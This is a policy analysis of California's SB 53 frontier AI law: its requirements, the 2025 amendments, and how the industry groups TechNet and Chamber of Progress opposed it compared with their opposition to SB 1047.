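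California later acted alone. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and the Office of the Governor of California announced it in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). By then Congress had not acted, which met the condition he had set in his veto message.

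## How did the groups respond to SB 53, and was that consistent?

Both groups opposed SB 53, although it was much weaker than SB 1047. Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while TechNet's position was "oppose unless amended", meaning it would drop its opposition if the legislature made certain changes. TechNet was consistent in its main objection, that size is a poor guide to danger, which its coalition had raised since March 2024. Chamber of Progress was less consistent, because it still complained of burdens on startups after the legislature had put the main duties on large companies. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but it is too mild to show whether SB 1047 would have driven developers out of California.

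### From the veto to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In their final report, published in June 2025, they called for companies to disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and cancer. They also favoured mandatory incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation, and protection for whistleblowers who report conduct that is dangerous but may not be illegal.

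Wiener's SB 53 had already passed the Senate 37–0 in May. His office then revised it to "more closely align" with the working group's report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. An Assembly committee strengthened the bill in July, and Wiener narrowed it again in early September. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the governor's office had helped shape those last amendments.

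### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

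- Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what they do to reduce it and how they secure unreleased model weights.
- All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller ones give basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions, while large ones also summarise their risk assessments.
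- All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- Developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.
- The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers.

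SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but SB 53 has no such prohibition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company can find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty to reduce it. The objection is right about the standards SB 53 itself sets, but a large developer must also follow its published framework, which has to cover how it applies safeguards. Skipping a promised safeguard could therefore be a violation, though a developer can reduce that risk by promising less.

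The penalties also differ. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation started at about $10 million and rose with the cost of the model. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million regardless of the model's cost. That cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

### What the legislature cut in 2025

The July version of SB 53 was stricter. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a requirement for annual independent audits of whether developers had followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

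By the next hearing, on 11 September, the bill no longer required audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed thirteen ways in which Wiener had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. The Attorney General could no longer change which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology would instead recommend such changes to the legislature. Developers would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, but would send confidential summaries to the state.

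The amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press's *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. But one change strengthened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50.

Newsom has since returned to outside checks by signing SB 813. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a framework for independent, third-party assessments of AI risks. That framework may not require annual audits, the duty that the 2025 amendments removed.

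### Where each group stood

In September, the Assembly committee listed Chamber of Progress as opposed to SB 53, and TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and CCIA as opposed unless amended. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared the week before.

The warning hardly matters for TechNet, because its joint letter with CalChamber and CCIA directly discusses the 5 September amendments. At the hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), CalChamber said it was still opposed unless amended. Robert Boykin of TechNet agreed and thanked Wiener for his work.

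Chamber of Progress's position is less clear. The letter that legislative staff quoted dates from July. At the September hearing, its representative, Alicia Priego, aligned it with "our fellow associations", whose opposition was conditional, but did not say whether Chamber of Progress's opposition was too. The next day, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still used the July letter as the argument against the amended bill but left Chamber of Progress off the list of opponents, probably through a clerical error. *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, an article on the new law from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that Chamber of Progress described the bill as "sweeping restrictions" that would "chill" entrepreneurship, which suggests that the group had not changed its mind.

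TechNet does not appear to have published a statement on the signing. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* only lists it among the opponents. Anthropic, which joined TechNet in 2024, supported SB 53, so the association again opposed a bill that one of its regulated members wanted.

### Chamber of Progress's letter

In its July letter, Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said the bill required detailed planning for "every conceivable misuse scenario". This was an exaggeration, like the group's similar 2024 complaint about "every conceivable harm". The July text required developers to describe their testing and safeguards "in specific detail", but only for catastrophic risks, and it let them choose their own methods.

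Chamber of Progress also attacked "an arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The July text of SB 53 set its threshold in computing operations, not dollars, and the $100 million figure that the Assembly committee was proposing to add referred to a developer's annual revenue. SB 1047 had used a $100 million compute cost threshold the year before. The group wrote that the threshold determined "eligibility for protections", so it may have been criticising an earlier draft of SB 53 that was mainly about whistleblowers.

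Its worry about publishing sensitive information was better founded. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details, but they had to describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, and that description might reveal something. The final law kept that rule but reduced how much developers had to publish.

Chamber of Progress also argued that the protocols would burden startups. In 2024 it had accused SB 1047 of favouring established companies over new ones. The September amendments to SB 53 did nearly the opposite, because developers with revenue below $500 million no longer needed a safety framework. If protecting startups had been the group's main concern, the final bill should have been much easier to accept. The group's other objections, to vague definitions and forced disclosure, could still justify opposing the bill, but "chill entrepreneurship" poorly described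 a law that required so little of small companies.

### What TechNet wanted changed

TechNet and its coalition partners set out their requests in a letter of 12 July, and Wiener granted several of them.

| Request in July | September text |
|---|---|
| Less detail in published safety protocols | A description of the developer's approach |
| Use of existing model cards as transparency reports | Allowed |
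| Contractors covered by a separate term instead of being defined as employees | Contractors lost whistleblower protection altogether, which the coalition had not asked for |
| No "scheme, or course of conduct" in the definition of catastrophic risk | Granted; only single incidents count |
| An intent standard for false statements | Partly granted; reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
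| Coverage based on a model's risk instead of a developer's size | Refused; a revenue threshold was added |
| Clear limits on duties for models that others modify | No express limit |
| At least 60 days to correct violations | Refused |

In September, the coalition again asked for limits on a developer's duties when unaffiliated companies substantially modify its model. The same concern had been its best argument against SB 1047, but it mattered less for SB 53, which does not make a developer responsible for preventing harm from other people's copies. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about reporting. A developer must report incidents involving "its" frontier models, and it isn't obvious whether that includes a version someone else has heavily altered. In July, the coalition had called such reporting infeasible, which was an overstatement because the deadline starts only when the developer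 discovers an incident.

The coalition warned that hackers or foreign governments might obtain trade secrets from the confidential summaries developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. The law tells the office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know and exempts the summaries from public records requests, but a statute can't guarantee that the office will keep them safe. The coalition also objected to sending summaries every three months, but the law lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule.

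The coalition's case for keeping existing whistleblower law was weaker. It noted that current law protects people who report illegal conduct, and liked the clarity of that rule. But the working group had warned that a company could break its own safety policy, and create a serious risk, without breaking any law. The coalition cited the group's report against other parts of the bill but did not cite it on this point. It also complained that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a standard, shortly after praising federal laws for protecting reports of "substantial and specific dangers".

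Finally, the coalition said that SB 53 imposed a $1 million fine for what could be a paperwork error. That is the maximum fine, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. The coalition also argued that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, but the law allows it to amend its report later. The request for a 60-day correction period is more reasonable for late or incomplete documents than for hidden incidents, because a developer that hid an incident could wait to be caught and then correct the record.

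### Did TechNet's coalition reverse itself on size?

Some of what the coalition wrote in 2025 does look like a reversal. In March 2024, it complained that SB 1047 reached customers who fine-tuned models. That August, the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that SB 1047 was "not limited to large developers". A year later, the legislature limited SB 53's main duties to large developers, and the coalition objected that the bill left out small ones. The committee had added a revenue threshold to avoid overburdening startups. Removing the threshold would have given any startup that trained a frontier model the same duties as Google, a longstanding TechNet member.

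The coalition had opposed regulating by size all along. In its first letter, which CCIA published, it said SB 1047 was "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow" because smaller models could be more dangerous than larger ones. It used almost the same sentence about SB 53 in July 2025. CalChamber also made this argument in its August 2024 alert, along with a complaint about the effect on small firms. The complaint was that these firms might lose access to the best models, not that they would have a developer's duties, so it is consistent with thinking that small developers may be dangerous. TechNet may not have signed that alert.

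The coalition had support from the working group, which called thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable" because small companies could build influential and potentially risky models. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. It also worried that such thresholds could cover huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 largely avoids covering those companies, since a company must also train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it does not solve the problem of small companies building risky models.

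DeepSeek is a poor example for the change the coalition wanted in September, though, because dropping the revenue test would not have brought its V3 model under the law. The company reported that V3, on which it built its well-known R1 model, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of SB 53's compute threshold. To cover V3, the legislature would also have had to lower or replace that threshold.

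The working group had doubts about compute too, and suggested using it, if at all, as an easy first filter for developers that might deserve closer scrutiny. The coalition quoted this in July. In September it focused on revenue and asked for a risk-based framework for "all frontier models", which SB 53 defines by compute.

The more serious inconsistency is about what should replace size. When the March 2024 version of SB 1047 included a benchmark test, the coalition said there was "little to no certainty" about what it meant in practice. By July 2025 it wanted California to focus on advanced capabilities, and suggested that the law might anticipate future national or international benchmarks. Benchmarks for dangerous abilities could be better than the general ones in SB 1047, but developers would have the same problem knowing in advance whether the law applied to them. In the passages the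 committee quoted, the coalition did not offer a test that would solve this.

Chamber of Progress adopted the size argument later, in a July 2025 letter warning that a cost threshold might miss "smaller models that pose significant real-world risks". Elsewhere in the letter, it dismissed as hypothetical the risks that the bill addressed. If small models do pose significant real risks, the case for some kind of safety law is stronger.

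### Would companies leave California?

In March 2024, TechNet's coalition predicted that SB 1047 would encourage developers to move to other states. Chamber of Progress used stronger language on its campaign page, saying technology companies would "flee the state" and take their tax revenue with them, and calling the threat of perjury a "surefire way" to drive developers out. Chamber of Progress was more cautious about SB 53, saying it "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad".

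Wiener answered the simplest version of this prediction well when he told the September hearing that the law applies to companies doing business in California, wherever they are based. A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have to comply if it kept selling in California. It might move anyway, out of general frustration with the state or fear of stricter laws to come.

The official reports on SB 53's first year are not due until 2027. From 1 January that year, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on safety incidents, and the Attorney General on whistleblower complaints. Both reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may show the number of incidents but not which companies complied. A low number of enforcement cases would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that developers were obeying the law or that the law was easy to satisfy.

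Open-weight releases would have been a useful test of SB 1047's effects, but continued releases under SB 53 are also weak evidence about the 2024 warnings, because SB 53 doesn't hold developers responsible for other people's changes to their models. Startup funding is a weak test too, because very few startups train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those with less than $500 million in revenue have only light duties.

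Counts of leading companies can also mislead. CalChamber said in August 2024 that California was home to 35 of the 50 leading AI companies. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office put the number at 32, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The difference doesn't mean that three companies left, because Newsom had already used the figure 32 in his veto message a year earlier, and such rankings change as new companies replace old ones.

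The threat to leave may also have weakened the laws that companies said would make them go. *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025), in the Los Angeles Times, reported that technology companies had told California politicians to back down from restrictive AI rules or they would leave. Activists thought the threat had worked, because politicians weakened or dropped some of the rules. If the activists were right, companies that stayed might have been bluffing, or might have stayed because they got the weaker rules they wanted.

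If SB 53 clearly caused a company to leave California, that would support the groups' prediction about SB 1047, which would have given the same company more reason to go. If companies stayed, that would be much weaker evidence against the prediction. Anthropic told the legislature that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and a company has little reason to leave a state over a requirement to publish a safety framework it already publishes. SB 1047 would have added yearly audits, a duty of reasonable care and penalties that grew with the cost of the model.
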